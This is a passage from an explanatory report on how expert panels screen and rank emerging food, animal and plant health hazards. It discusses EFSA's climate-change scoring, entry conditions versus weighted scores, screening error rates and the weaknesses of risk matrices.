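Deltas for likelihood varied widely between issues, from −0.91 to 1.96. Likelihood could plausibly fall for some hazards, such as a crop fungus that needs cool, damp weather. Climate-ADAPT lists marine biotoxins, which include the ciguatera toxins, among the issues more likely to emerge. Their deltas are not necessarily the largest, since a hazard that is likely in the future may already have been likely in the past.

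The lower quartile of the deltas for likelihood was zero. This means that the experts judged at least a quarter of the scored issues, or about 25, no more likely to emerge in the changed climate, even though these issues had passed the test for a link with climate. The difference between a link and sensitivity matters in practice, because a panel that used only the yes-or-no test to list climate-sensitive hazards would have included all of these issues.

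According to Climate-ADAPT's summary of the findings, climate change will probably make new and re-emerging hazards more likely to emerge and their effects more severe, longer-lasting or more frequent. The medians support this for the list as a whole, but it does not hold for every issue.

A delta of zero can have several causes. Climate change may affect a hazard too slightly for any expert to change a score, or its effect may come only after 2050. The issue may already have had the top score in the reference period. One expert's increase may also have cancelled another's decrease. Readers need the separate scores and the experts' reasons to tell these causes apart.

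Small deltas also need caution because each one is an average over so few experts. If one expert's change is typically off by about 0.7 points, as in the earlier calculation, averaging over 2.8 experts reduces the error to about 0.4, which is still larger than the median delta. The change for a single issue near the median could therefore easily be noise. The median over 101 issues is much steadier because independent errors largely cancel.

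Errors that the experts share do not cancel out. All the experts knew that the project was about climate change, and some may have raised their scores for 2021–2050 because they thought a rise was expected. If so, the true deltas are smaller than the reported ones. This makes the zeros more convincing, because the experts gave them despite that expectation.

### Weaknesses in the scores

EFSA criticised several parts of its own method, including the ambiguous terms in the impact scale. A plant pathologist might call the loss of a tenth of a harvest severe, while a colleague reserves the word for the loss of half. Subtracting one period's score from the other's removes some of this disagreement, but the first pathologist still reaches the top of the scale at a smaller loss. A panel can avoid most of the problem by defining each level with a quantity or an example, such as "more than 1,000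 people in hospital in a year".

Some panels were also two-peaked, with one group of experts scoring low and another scoring high. Suppose one expert gives 1, 2 and 3 for the future and another gives 3, 4 and 5. Pooling their distributions gives the following:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second expert | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
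| Pooled | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The pooled mean is 3.0, a score that both experts thought improbable. They may disagree about the evidence, in which case a Delphi round might help, as long as they exchange reasons as well as numbers. Or one may have the Baltic in mind and the other the Mediterranean, in which case the panel should score each sea separately. Either way, the organisers have to look at the whole distribution before they use the mean.

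The number of experts varied from issue to issue, which makes the issues harder to compare. If individual experts' changes are typically off by 0.7, a delta based on five experts is typically off by about 0.3. Issues with few experts will therefore tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of any ordered list, because their deltas are noisier. Adding experts would reduce this noise. If that isn't possible, the organisers can print the number of experts beside each delta and withhold any based on only one or two.

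The fourth weakness is that EFSA averaged the scores, which treats them as equally spaced and can put two issues in the wrong order. Suppose the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 illnesses a year. For issue X, both experts move from 1 to 2, so the delta is 1.0 and the average increase is 9 illnesses a year. For issue Y, one expert moves from 3 to 4 and the other stays at 3, so the delta is only 0.5 but the average increase is 450. A panel that attaches quantities to its levels can average the quantities instead of the scores. A panel without quantities can at least report how many experts raised, lowered or kept their score.

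Unequal spacing also makes the two criteria hard to compare, because a point on the likelihood scale need not equal a point on the impact scale. The median delta was higher for likelihood than for impact, but only by 0.08. This difference might mean that the climate affects whether a hazard appears more than it affects how much harm follows.

### The issues that nobody scored

Twenty-eight of the 129 issues never received a score. They included over half of the plant health issues, because EFSA did not have enough experts on them. All 28 had passed the test for relevance, and nobody had judged them unimportant or insensitive to climate, so the shortage of experts acted as a second, unintended screen.

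Leaving issues unscored can distort comparisons between fields. Suppose 20 plant health issues pass the first test, only eight are scored, and four of those are sensitive to climate. A reader of the results would count four sensitive issues, but if the other 12 are similar, the true number is ten. Compared with a field where every issue was scored, plant health would seem less affected by climate than it is.

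The other 12 may not be similar either. A field usually has few available experts because it is small or new, and an agency looking for emerging risks would expect to find surprises in such fields. Losing issues this way therefore does more damage than losing 28 at random.

The make-up of the network may have influenced the results. Climate-ADAPT lists the World Organisation for Animal Health as a partner but no body that deals only with plant health, although FAO works on it. Two of the partners, EuroCigua and GlobalHAB, study ciguatera and harmful algal blooms, and marine biotoxins were among the issues found more likely to emerge. The evidence on warming seas may well justify that result, but a panel with several specialists in one subject will more easily see and describe the dangers there than in a subject where it has none.

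A panel can guard against this by comparing its list of issues with its members' expertise before scoring starts, and recruiting experts for any issues that no member can score. If it cannot find them, it can ask experts from neighbouring fields to score those issues with wide ranges between the lowest and highest values. At a minimum, it should list the unscored issues separately as "not assessed" in its published results, so that readers don't mistake a missing score for a low one.

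### Scoresheets in place of a ranking

When EFSA launched the survey, it promised a method that would allow it to "rank and prioritise risks", according to the call that Seed World passed on. In the 2020 report, EFSA declined to rank the risks and published scoresheets instead. EFSA's *Climate change and food safety* explains that these scoresheets characterise the possible effects of climate change on a wide range of issues.

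EFSA's decision not to produce a full ranking was sensible. Issues had fewer than three assessments each on average, and the typical error was larger than the median delta, so most places in the middle of a ranking would have meant very little. But without a ranking, an official with money to study ten issues has only the scoresheets to choose them from. EFSA could perhaps have gone a little further without ranking every issue, for instance by naming a group of issues that rose clearly in the view of at least four or five experts.

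It is unclear whether EFSA has since reused or changed the method. In April 2026, Climate-ADAPT was still citing the 2020 results, and in June the newest milestone on EFSA's climate change page was still the 2020 report. This is weak evidence that EFSA has done neither, since an agency can repeat an exercise or borrow parts of it without updating a public page. Georgiev and colleagues report that EFSA's horizon scanning in 2025 did identify broader drivers and trends, including technological innovations, environmental changes and geopolitical developments. But such scanning does not require scoring hazards under two sets of conditions, which the CLEFSA experts did.

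## Sensitivity as a condition of entry or as one part of the score

CLEFSA excluded any issue with no link to climate, however harmful. EFSA could instead have listed every issue and had the experts score sensitivity to climate as one of several criteria. A severe hazard with little connection to climate would then have stayed on the list and might have ranked near the top. Agencies and researchers use both designs, which can produce quite different lists from the same judgements.

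### One set of ratings, two leaders

Suppose a panel rates three hazards from 1 to 5 on driver sensitivity (weighted 0.4) and severity (weighted 0.6).

| Hazard | Sensitivity | Severity | Weighted score | Score if sensitivity must be at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 | 3.4 | removed |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

On the weighted score alone, P leads. If the panel requires a sensitivity of at least 3, P disappears and R leads.

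Decision theorists call the weighted score compensatory, because a high value on one criterion can make up for a low value on another. With these weights, one point of severity makes up for 1.5 points of sensitivity. P is two points below R on sensitivity, which lowers its total by 0.8 relative to R's, and two points above R on severity, which raises it by 1.2. The entry condition is non-compensatory, because it excludes P however high its severity score is.

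In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky described elimination by aspects, a non-compensatory way of choosing. Someone looking for a flat picks a feature that matters, such as a rent below some limit, and drops every flat that lacks it. They repeat this with other features until one flat is left. In Tversky's model the features are picked at random, with important ones more likely to be picked early, so the same person may choose a different flat on another day. A panel that screens risks by driver sensitivity does one round of elimination, using a feature fixed in advance, and then usually switches to a weighted score.

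Writers on multi-criteria decision analysis also distinguish conjunctive rules, which require an option to meet every minimum, from disjunctive rules, which require it to meet only one. A panel that admitted any hazard with a sensitivity of at least 3 or a severity of 5 would keep P.

An entry condition on sensitivity can produce results that no weighting can. In the example, P leads whenever sensitivity has less than half the weight, and Q leads whenever it has more than half. At exactly half, all three hazards score 3.0, so R never leads alone. R comes first under the entry condition because the panel removes P for low sensitivity and then judges the other two mainly on severity. A panel that wants hazards that are both fairly sensitive and fairly severe may be unable to put them first by adjusting the weights.

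Multiplying the two ratings is a compromise. P gets 1 × 5 = 5, Q gets 8 and R gets 9. A product penalises a very low mark more than a sum does, though a high mark on the other rating still helps. If the scale starts at 0, a zero for sensitivity makes the product zero, which works much like an entry condition.

An entry condition can also exclude a hazard over a single point in its sensitivity rating, and experts' ratings can easily be off by that much. A hazard rated 2 for sensitivity and 5 for severity would have a weighted score of 3.8, higher than any in the table, but the condition excludes it. A hazard rated 3 for sensitivity and 1 for severity would stay in, though it would score only 1.8.

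### How a weighted score can lose the driver

Weighted scores have the opposite weakness, which is clear in two Canadian tools. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Tools for Prioritising Emerging or Re-Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Cox, Sanchez and Revie, 2013) presents both, which were designed to rank the human and animal diseases that might emerge in Canada in response to climate change. Each tool adds up weighted marks on 40 criteria. Twelve concern the influence of climate, and the rest cover epidemiology, control, disease burden, and economic and social effects. Sixty-four experts had supplied the weights in an earlier survey, reported in *The Use of Expert Opinion to Assess the Risk of Emergence* (Cox, Revie and Sanchez, 2012).

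The team tried the tools on nine diseases. It included foot-and-mouth disease as one that climate should hardly affect, because it spreads by direct contact, and the experts agreed that climate had little influence. It still came fourth of nine in the spreadsheet tool, mainly because of its epidemiology and its economic, social and environmental impact, a group that contained the most heavily weighted criteria. Bluetongue, a virus of cattle and sheep that midges carry, came second on the climate criteria but seventh overall. Foot-and-mouth disease resembles hazard P, and bluetongue resembles hazard Q. An official who read the ranking as a list of the diseases most likely to arrive with a warmer climate would be misled about both.

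Cox and colleagues also cut the spreadsheet to the ten criteria with the highest weights, which removed many of the climate criteria. The order hardly changed. Foot-and-mouth disease overtook West Nile virus, the disease that had scored highest on climate, and cholera overtook bluetongue. They concluded that a shorter tool might work well enough. The result also suggests that the climate criteria had little effect on the ranking, even though the tool was designed to rank diseases by climate, but nine diseases are too few to be sure. The second tool, built in software called M-MACBETH, was less stable. When it was cut from 40 criteria to ten, cholera rose from eighth to second and giardiasis, an intestinal infection, fell from second to sixth.

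Scoring unknown effects as 0 makes the loss worse. On ten of the 12 climate criteria, a disease gets 0 if climate change would not affect it, would hold it back, or has an unknown effect on it. Cholera got a low climate score partly because the experts were unsure about at least eight of the criteria. In a weighted score, these zeros lower a disease's rank. If the panel used the same climate score as an entry condition, the zeros could exclude the disease altogether. Cox and colleagues point out that users who want to highlight poorly understood diseases can give "unknown" a higher value.

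A criterion's weight limits how much it can change a hazard's score, and people disagree widely about weights. *Prioritisation of zoonotic diseases for coordinated surveillance systems* (Berezowski, de Balogh and colleagues, 2023) ranked diseases that pass between animals and people so that European countries could decide which to monitor together. Each country answered ten questions about each of 45 diseases. One question was which drivers, such as climate change, changes in land use or changes in animal farming and trade, could cause the disease to emerge or return. A disease scored 0 if the country named no drivers, 1 for one or two and 2 for more. Like any count of links, this score does not measure how strongly a disease would respond to the drivers.

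The driver question contributed to a criterion called likelihood of introduction or re-emergence. The other three criteria were epidemic potential, conditions for establishment and severity of harm. Fifteen countries divided 100 points among the four, and some of the differences were large.

| Country | Introduction or re-emergence | Epidemic potential | Conditions for establishment | Severity of harm |
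|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Spain | 15 | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| France | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Germany | 25 | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Sweden | 40 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

The answer about drivers could change a disease's final score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by at most 10 points with the Dutch weights and by up to 40 with the Swedish weights. To show how much the choice of weights mattered, Berezowski and colleagues combined every country's scores with every country's weights and reported the range of results for each disease.

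The study also combined the driver mark with a mark for how close the disease was and how many routes it had into the country. According to the study's text, the higher of the two marks counted, but its table of formulas gives the median, which for two marks is halfway between them. The difference matters for any disease already present in a country, because presence earned the top mark of 4. If the higher mark counts, the driver mark has no effect on such a disease, but if the median counts, the disease gets 2 with no drivers and 4 with more than two.

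### What an entry condition asks of the evidence

Using sensitivity as a condition of entry takes one judgement per hazard, so 100 hazards need 100 judgements, compared with 4,000 for a tool with 40 criteria. But that one judgement decides whether a hazard is scored at all, and the evidence for it often shows only that a link exists between the hazard and a driver of change.

Lindgren, Andersson and colleagues (2012), in *Monitoring EU Emerging Infectious Disease Risk Due to Climate Change*, judged European diseases by their link with climate and their severity. According to Baylis (2015), in *Potential impact of climate change on emerging infections in the UK*, they carried out a systematic review and then a weighted risk analysis, and found that 26 of 53 reportable diseases were directly or indirectly linked to climate. Van Poelvoorde, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Can Wastewater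 Surveillance Enhance Genomic Tracking of Climate-Driven Pathogens?*, later added the Zika virus using a similar evaluation. They rated the strength of its link with climate as medium, because heat, floods and drought favour the mosquitoes that carry it. They also rated its impact on European society as medium, after it spread within southern France in 2019.

By these accounts, the link with climate seems to have been both a condition of entry and part of the score. The 27 diseases without a link dropped out, and the rest were rated on the strength of the link as well as on severity. Neither account gives a formula for adding the two ratings. Keeping them separate has some merit, because a reader can then see that a disease is severe but only weakly linked to climate, and decide what to do about it.

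Requiring only some link to climate is a weak filter. Baylis reports that 66% of the 157 pathogens that McIntyre and colleagues studied had at least one climate driver, so a panel using this test would have kept those pathogens and half of Lindgren's list. It would mostly have excluded diseases that pass directly from person to person. Baylis names tuberculosis, childhood viruses and sexually transmitted infections as having few or no reported associations with climate. A list of climate-sensitive diseases can reasonably omit tuberculosis, but a general register of health threats would need to include it.

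The panel must also decide whether indirect effects count. Baylis cites an analysis of more than 300 disease outbreaks that attributed 3% of them to climate and weather and 11% to changes in land use and agriculture, which climate also affects. Lindgren and colleagues counted indirect links, but Cox and colleagues excluded them, along with extreme events such as floods, as too unpredictable. A disease could therefore pass one team's test and fail the other's even if the teams agreed about its biology.

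The amount of research on a hazard can also influence the result. McIntyre and colleagues found that pathogens with more climate drivers occurred in more European countries. They suggest this may simply be because widespread pathogens are studied more. If so, an entry condition would favour well-studied pathogens.

Panels can set entry conditions that have nothing to do with drivers. Berezowski and colleagues began with 125 diseases and applied seven exclusion rules. They removed diseases that:

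- spread only through food or water
- mattered only because of antimicrobial resistance
- had no proven ability to pass between animals and people
- had negligible impact on public health
- had a negligible chance of entering the EU
- had no animal host
- appeared on the list without an exact species.

That left 50 diseases. Each country then named the 25 it considered least relevant, and EFSA dropped only the five that every country had named, so a disease stayed on the list if at least one country had not named it. Each disease had ten questions, so cutting the list from 125 to 45 reduced the work from 1,250 answers per country to 450. EFSA also filled in two of the ten answers for each disease in advance.

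The rule about entering the EU removed diseases whose animal hosts or carriers, such as particular mosquitoes, are currently absent from Europe. A warmer climate may change that. But the question about drivers came later in the procedure, so the diseases this rule removed were never scored on their response to climate.

### Keeping a way back

A panel can soften an entry condition by returning to the hazards it set aside. Farkas, Zentai and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging risk identification in the food chain*, describe a system at the University of Veterinary Medicine Budapest that does this with food safety news. It collects 700 to 800 news items a week, or about 78,000 over 2022 and 2023, and software groups them into topics. The team then works through them in three stages:

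1. One member looks at the week's topics and picks out possible issues, keeping uncertain and borderline cases.
2. The team and specialists check each case against a definition of emerging risk close to EFSA's. They drop the cases that fail, pass them to interested parties or keep them for another look when there is more information.
3. The team scores the remaining cases on much the same criteria as EFSA uses, such as severity and spread, and on whether suitable control measures exist.

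Stage 2 is non-compensatory because a familiar hazard with stable exposure fails however severe it is. Stage 3 uses a score with a threshold, so it acts as a second screen. The team monitors issues below the threshold and periodically re-evaluates them. Cox and colleagues suggest using their own totals similarly, with a high score leading to a full risk assessment. A panel can therefore screen with a compensatory rule if it is willing to score everything first.

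In two years the team picked out 611 cases and confirmed 164. It classed 55 of these as drivers, such as alternatives to animal-based food, and 109 as risks. The system does not use driver sensitivity as a criterion at any stage, so it shows only how a panel might handle the hazards it sets aside.

The Budapest team can reconsider issues it has set aside with little extra work because it receives a steady flow of news anyway. When a new item concerns an old issue, the team links it to the earlier record, and a major change in exposure leads to an immediate update. A panel that meets once every few years has no such flow of news and would have to schedule a second look. Farkas and colleagues do not report how many of the issues they set aside later came back and passed, so readers cannot tell how much the second look achieves.

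Berezowski and colleagues gave excluded diseases a more limited chance of being reconsidered. Of the 75 diseases that the exclusion rules removed, they marked 12 as potentially relevant in future, including bat coronaviruses and several other virus groups. They also put "Disease X", a stand-in for an unknown future disease, on the final priority list without scoring it like the others. An unknown disease has no record of links or impacts, so it could hardly have met an entry condition or earned a place by its score.

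### Choosing by the purpose of the list

Whether sensitivity should be a condition of entry or one part of the score depends mostly on what the list is for. Suppose disease A causes 10,000 cases a year now and would still cause 10,000 after 2°C of warming, while disease B, which is equally severe, would rise from 1,000 to 3,000. A health ministry that wants to reduce illness overall should care more about A. An agency with money for adapting to climate change should care more about B, because warming adds 2,000 cases of B and none of A. An entry condition suits the agency, since A is irrelevant to its task however much harm it already causes. The ministry would do better with sensitivity as one part of the score, or with no sensitivity criterion at all, as long as it estimates how many people each disease will harm in future.

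An entry condition is also easier to explain. A panel can tell a critic that it excluded tuberculosis because it found no sign that the disease responds to climate, and the critic can offer evidence that it does. A low place in a weighted ranking is harder to challenge because it may result from any of 40 marks or 40 weights. Cox and colleagues found it useful to report a separate score for each group of criteria, which makes the reasons for a ranking easier to see. Some of their experts wanted to assess likelihood and impact in separate exercises, but the team kept them together, partly because economic and social impact considerably influences policy.

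Weighted scores use all the information, and a small error in one rating changes a hazard's score only slightly. These advantages matter more when the ratings are rough. A panel with good measurements of driver sensitivity can set a cutoff with some confidence, but one with only quick guesses will separate hazards that it cannot reliably tell apart.

Decision makers may use the scores to inform their choice without following either rule exactly. EFSA proposed that the countries accept the top five diseases from its ranking and drop the bottom ten, but not all of them agreed. They settled on five diseases by drawing on both EFSA's ranking and a separate list from the EU's disease control agency, and chose five more by vote. Hantavirus infection and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever tied for the last of these places, and the fever won a second vote by 28 to 22.

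### Counting the same driver twice

A panel may use the same driver twice, first to admit a hazard and then to rate how likely the harm will be in future. This is a mistake only if the driver adds to the score both times.

Take two hazards with the same impact. Sensitivity here is the number of points by which the driver raises likelihood.

| Hazard | Likelihood now | Sensitivity | Future likelihood | Impact |
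|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Steady | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Under the future conditions, the two risks are equal. Now suppose the panel gives sensitivity a weight of 0.2 and future likelihood and impact 0.4 each. The growing hazard scores 0.4 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 3.2, and the steady one scores 0 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8. The growing hazard wins only because its growth counts twice, once as sensitivity and once within future likelihood. Since future likelihood is present likelihood plus sensitivity, the formula comes to:

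score = 0.6 × sensitivity + 0.4 × present likelihood + 0.4 × impact

The panel gave sensitivity the largest weight, not the smallest as it had thought. If it aims to rank future risks, this is an error, and it should drop the separate mark for sensitivity.

The same formula can be right if the panel has another reason to prefer growing hazards. For example, existing programmes may already deal with the steady hazard, so a new study of the growing one would achieve more. The panel can test this by asking whether it would still choose the growing hazard if it knew that both would be equally likely and equally harmful in future. If it would, it should state the reason and take the combined effect into account when setting the weight.

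Using the driver as an entry condition is usually harmless. Every hazard that passes has met the same condition and gets no points for it, so the driver affects the ranking of the remaining hazards only through their future likelihood. In CLEFSA, a link with climate got an issue onto the list but did not add to its score. Berezowski and colleagues likewise removed diseases with negligible health impact and later scored the rest on health impact, without giving any disease credit for it twice.

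An entry condition can still distort the results in two ways. The experts may raise a hazard's future likelihood because they know it passed the screen, as some of CLEFSA's experts may have done. The organisers can reduce this by having different people do the scoring, or by not telling the scorers how each hazard did. The panel may also treat the hazards that pass as typical of the whole list. If a driver adds one point to 30 hazards and nothing to the other 70, the average increase is 0.3 points for the whole list but 1.0 for the 30 that pass. A report that gave only the second figure would greatly exaggerate the driver's overall effect.

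Double counting is harder to spot when a criterion reflects sensitivity to a driver without naming it. The Canadian tools based their marks for type of organism on experts' views of how likely each type was to respond to climate, and viruses got the top mark. Diseases also got five marks if insects or ticks carry them and one if they spread by contact. The tools also scored the 12 climate criteria, whose weights again depended on how the disease spreads. A virus that mosquitoes carry could therefore earn credit several times for much the same sensitivity. Foot-and-mouth disease got the top mark for being a virus, although the experts who assessed it thought that climate hardly affected it.

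Berezowski and colleagues checked their questions for such overlaps before scoring anything, by asking whether a person could answer each one without knowing the answers to the others. The questions on how close a disease was and on its routes into the country failed this test, because a disease already present needs no route. The team merged them into a single scale from 0 to 8. A disease outside the EU with one or two possible routes gets 2, one at the border with three or four gets 6, and one already in the country gets 8.

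## What a screen discards by mistake, and where to set the cut

A panel that screens risks by their sensitivity to drivers of change will sometimes discard a hazard that full assessment would have rated high. It cannot avoid every such miss, but it can estimate how many there are and decide how many to accept. Doctors do the same with quick tests for a disease, which miss some patients and alarm some healthy people.

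### A screen with known error rates

Suppose full assessment would rate ten of 100 hazards high, and the screen keeps 80% of those ten and 20% of the other 90.

| | Full assessment would rate high | Full assessment would not rate high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Discarded | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The screen keeps 80% of the high hazards (its hit rate) and 20% of the others (its false-alarm rate). Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity", which is unrelated to driver sensitivity. Before the screen, each hazard has a 10% chance of being high. Afterwards, the chance is 8/26, or 31%, for a kept hazard and 2/74, or 2.7%, for a discarded one.

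These chances also depend on the base rate, the share of hazards on the list that are high. If only two of the 100 were high, the same screen would keep an average of 1.6 of them and 19.6 of the other 98. Only 7.5% of the kept hazards would then be high, and 0.5% of the discarded ones.

Ecologists have debated this effect because governments screen imported plants for species that might become weeds. *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) pointed out that probably few introduced plants become pests, so false alarms far outnumber correct predictions even when a screen is accurate. Researchers had often hidden this problem by testing screens on lists with an unnaturally high share of weeds. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness, with emphasis on weed risk assessment* (Lonsdale, Pheloung and Caley, 2007) corrected an Australian screen for this bias and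 found that a plant's estimated chance of becoming a weed depended heavily on the assumed base rate. *Weed risk assessment* concludes that such screens are usually too inaccurate for low base rates, even after allowing for the costs and benefits of each decision.

### When a discarded hazard is worth assessing

A panel should assess a hazard when the expected loss from missing it is greater than the cost of assessing it:

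p × L > C

Here p is the probability that full assessment would rate the hazard high, L is the loss from missing a high hazard, and C is the cost of one assessment. The break-even value of p is therefore C/L.

If five experts spend two hours each on a hazard, as in the earlier example, one assessment takes ten expert hours. If preventing a miss is worth 50 assessments, a hazard is worth assessing when its chance of being a miss is above 1/50, or 2%. The chance in the discarded group is 2.7%, so that group deserves assessment too. Assessing all 74 hazards would prevent two misses, worth 100 assessments, for a net gain of 26. The panel would do better to leave the group alone only if preventing a miss were worth less than 37 assessments.

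The 2.7% is an average, and if the screen gives graded ratings, the panel can pick out the discarded hazards most likely to be high. Suppose 30 of them fell just below the cut and have a 5% chance each of being high, while the other 44 have a chance of about 1.1% each. The panel should assess only the 30. This takes 30 assessments and prevents an average of 1.5 misses, worth 75 assessments, so the net gain rises to 45. With a yes-or-no test, like the one CLEFSA used to admit issues, the panel couldn't tell the two groups apart.

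L is the hardest number to estimate, but a panel that can't estimate it directly can work backwards from its own decision. Dropping all 74 hazards implies that avoiding a miss is worth less than 37 assessments, or 370 expert hours, and few agencies would defend that figure for a hazard that could kill people. But L should include only the harm that an assessment would prevent. If an agency acts on half of its high ratings, L falls to 25 assessments, the break-even probability rises to 4%, and the discarded group as a whole is no longer worth assessing.

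A recent screen of garden and street trees shows how much depends on where the cut is set. In *Emerging Invasion Risks of Non-Native Urban Trees in Continental Europe*, Britvec, Piria and colleagues (2026) rated 34 species with a standard 55-question questionnaire. Databases and earlier studies already classed 15 of them as invasive. On the 49 questions that leave out future climate, the team rated eight of these 15 high, six medium and one low. Of the other 19, it rated two high and 17 medium.

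If only the high-rated trees went on to full assessment, the hit rate would be 53% and the false-alarm rate 11%. If the medium-rated trees went on too, the hit rate would rise to 93%, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 100%, because all 19 trees not known to be invasive would go on. The screen would then remove only the Japanese cherry, which is a known invader. The team set the line between medium and high using these same trees, so the error rates for new species would probably be higher.

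### When there is money for only thirty assessments

Many panels have a fixed budget, so they can't always follow the break-even rule. Suppose this panel has the budget for 30 assessments. After it assesses the 26 retained hazards, it has four places left, which should go to the hazards just below the cut. By the break-even rule, another 26 of those hazards are worth assessing, but the budget doesn't cover them.

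Analysts should therefore use the screen to decide which hazards to score first, and leave the other 70 for the next round. Kostirko and colleagues found that public health risk registers cover at least the next five years and that analysts revisit the threats every year. A similar yearly review would give the remaining hazards a regular chance to be reconsidered.

The screen is well worth using even when only 30 hazards can be scored. Thirty hazards chosen at random would include, on average, three of the ten high ones, while the first 30 in the screen's order would include about eight.

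### Why real screens may miss more

A hit rate of 80% is optimistic if driver sensitivity is only weakly correlated with the final score. With no correlation at all, a screen that keeps 26 of the 100 hazards keeps, on average, 2.6 of the 10 high-scoring ones and misses 7.4. The discarded group then has the same average share of high-scoring hazards as the full list, so the panel has wasted the time it spent screening.

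The correlation can be this low for infectious diseases. McIntyre and colleagues compared their evidence on climate with the estimated burden of 25 diseases, measured in years of healthy life lost. The 18 diseases (72%) linked to at least one climate driver accounted for only 57.8% of the burden, mainly because HIV, which causes the largest burden, had no link. Tuberculosis, with the second largest burden, was linked only to altitude, which they count as a secondary driver. A panel that accepted only primary drivers, such as temperature and rainfall, would have kept 16 diseases and 37.0% of the burden.

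In the same figures, seven of the ten diseases with the largest burden have a climate link, as do 11 of the other 15. A screen that kept every disease with any climate link would therefore have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 73%, which is no better than choosing at random. This comparison uses present burden, so it matters less to a panel concerned only with the effects of climate change.

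Vague criteria make the errors more random. If experts misunderstand the question so badly that half of the screening decisions amount to chance, and the screen still keeps 26 hazards, the hit rate falls from 80% to 53% and the number of missed hazards rises from two to nearly five. A more exact definition of sensitivity can prevent some of these errors. *A Generalizable Prioritization Protocol for Climate-Sensitive Zoonotic Diseases*, for example, defines sensitivity by the type of climate hazard, the biological mechanism through which it affects transmission, and the resulting harm to people or animals.

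A blind spot that all the experts share is harder to correct than independent errors. If each of five experts has a 20% chance of missing a given high hazard and their errors are independent, a majority will miss it only about 6% of the time. If all five miss it together because they lack the same piece of knowledge, the chance stays at 20%. Asking the same people to check their list doesn't help much. The zoonotic disease protocol recommends presenting the results to the workshop's participants for feedback, as a "qualitative validation of the process". This may catch slips, but it can't reveal a disease that none of them understands.

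Some dangerous hazards never reach the screen because nobody listed them. If there were two of these besides the ten, the panel would miss four high hazards out of 12, and moving the cut would not recover those two. Ioannou, Cadena and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritization of hazards for risk and resilience management*, suggest adding near misses that could recur with greater force and events that have never happened but plausibly could have under slightly different circumstances. This lengthens the list, but it is one of the few ways to find hazards with no record of harm.

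### Full assessment makes mistakes too

So far the example has treated full assessment as correct, but many organisations score hazards with a risk matrix, a table that converts categories of likelihood and severity into a priority such as low, medium or high. Louis Anthony Cox (not the Cox of the Canadian disease tools) found mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and it can do worse than chance where frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

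The reversal is easy to reproduce in a matrix with two levels on each axis. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, and each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 falls in a medium cell because its likelihood is high, but its risk is 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065. A hazard with likelihood and severity both at 0.375 falls in the low cell, although its risk is 0.141, more than twice as large.

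Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this criticism on 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on, using mostly Canadian data. Severe infections, such as HIV, were rare among donors and mild ones were common, which is the pattern Cox warned about. Even so, every infection the matrix rated medium carried more risk than every one it rated low. The team got a reversal only by adding four hypothetical hazards based on the trend in the data. However, the matrix gave the same low rating to hazards whose risks differed by as much as a thousandfold.

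Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. That seems reasonable, though their test was fairly lenient. They calculated the "observed" risks from the same severity categories they had used to place the infections in the matrix, so misjudging an infection's severity would have affected both sides of the comparison. Replacing categories with calculated probabilities doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Ioannou and colleagues cite an estimate that such calculations can be uncertain by three orders of magnitude in either direction.

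Experts also make mistakes when scoring, so a panel can't conclude that its screen works just because the scores agree with it. Suppose there are three other dangerous hazards that the experts know nothing about, so they discard all three in the screen and would also score them low. The measured hit rate is still 8 out of 10, or 80%, but the true rate is 8 out of 13, or 62%.

In the tree study, six of the 55 questions ask how climate change would alter the risk, and Britvec and colleagues report the points for them separately. A panel that kept only the trees with a positive climate score would have kept nine of the ten that the other 49 questions rated high, but only eight of the 15 known invaders. The close agreement between the two sets of questions is not surprising, because one assessor answered all the questions about a given tree and the climate questions refer back to the risks in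 the other 49.

Outside records are a better check than a second opinion from the same expert, but they also contain errors. *The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool* describes a test that counted a plant as non-invasive if people had grown it in California for at least 30 years with no record of escape. Lonsdale notes that some species take hundreds of years to become invasive, so a few of the plants counted as non-invasive may not have spread yet.

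### Three ways to look again at the discards

The most direct way to estimate the miss rate is to score a random sample of the discarded hazards. The scorers should not know which hazards were discarded, because that knowledge could bias their scores.

Scoring a sample of 20 discarded hazards takes 200 expert hours. If the 74 discarded hazards include two high ones, there is a 53% chance that the sample will contain neither. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the panel would have to score 58 of the 74. A small sample is therefore too weak to measure how many high hazards a fairly good screen misses, though it can reveal that a screen is useless. If the discarded group held seven high hazards, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. In this example, the sample is also worth the effort, since the 20 assessments find an average of 0.54 high hazards,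 which is worth 27 assessments.

The panel can also let a single expert rescue a hazard that the others rejected. This is useful when one expert has information the others lack, but the number of rescues needs a limit. Suppose five experts each have the error rates of the original screen, make their errors independently, and can rescue as many hazards as they like. The panel would keep nearly all the high hazards and 67% of the others, about 70 hazards in total, and would save little time.

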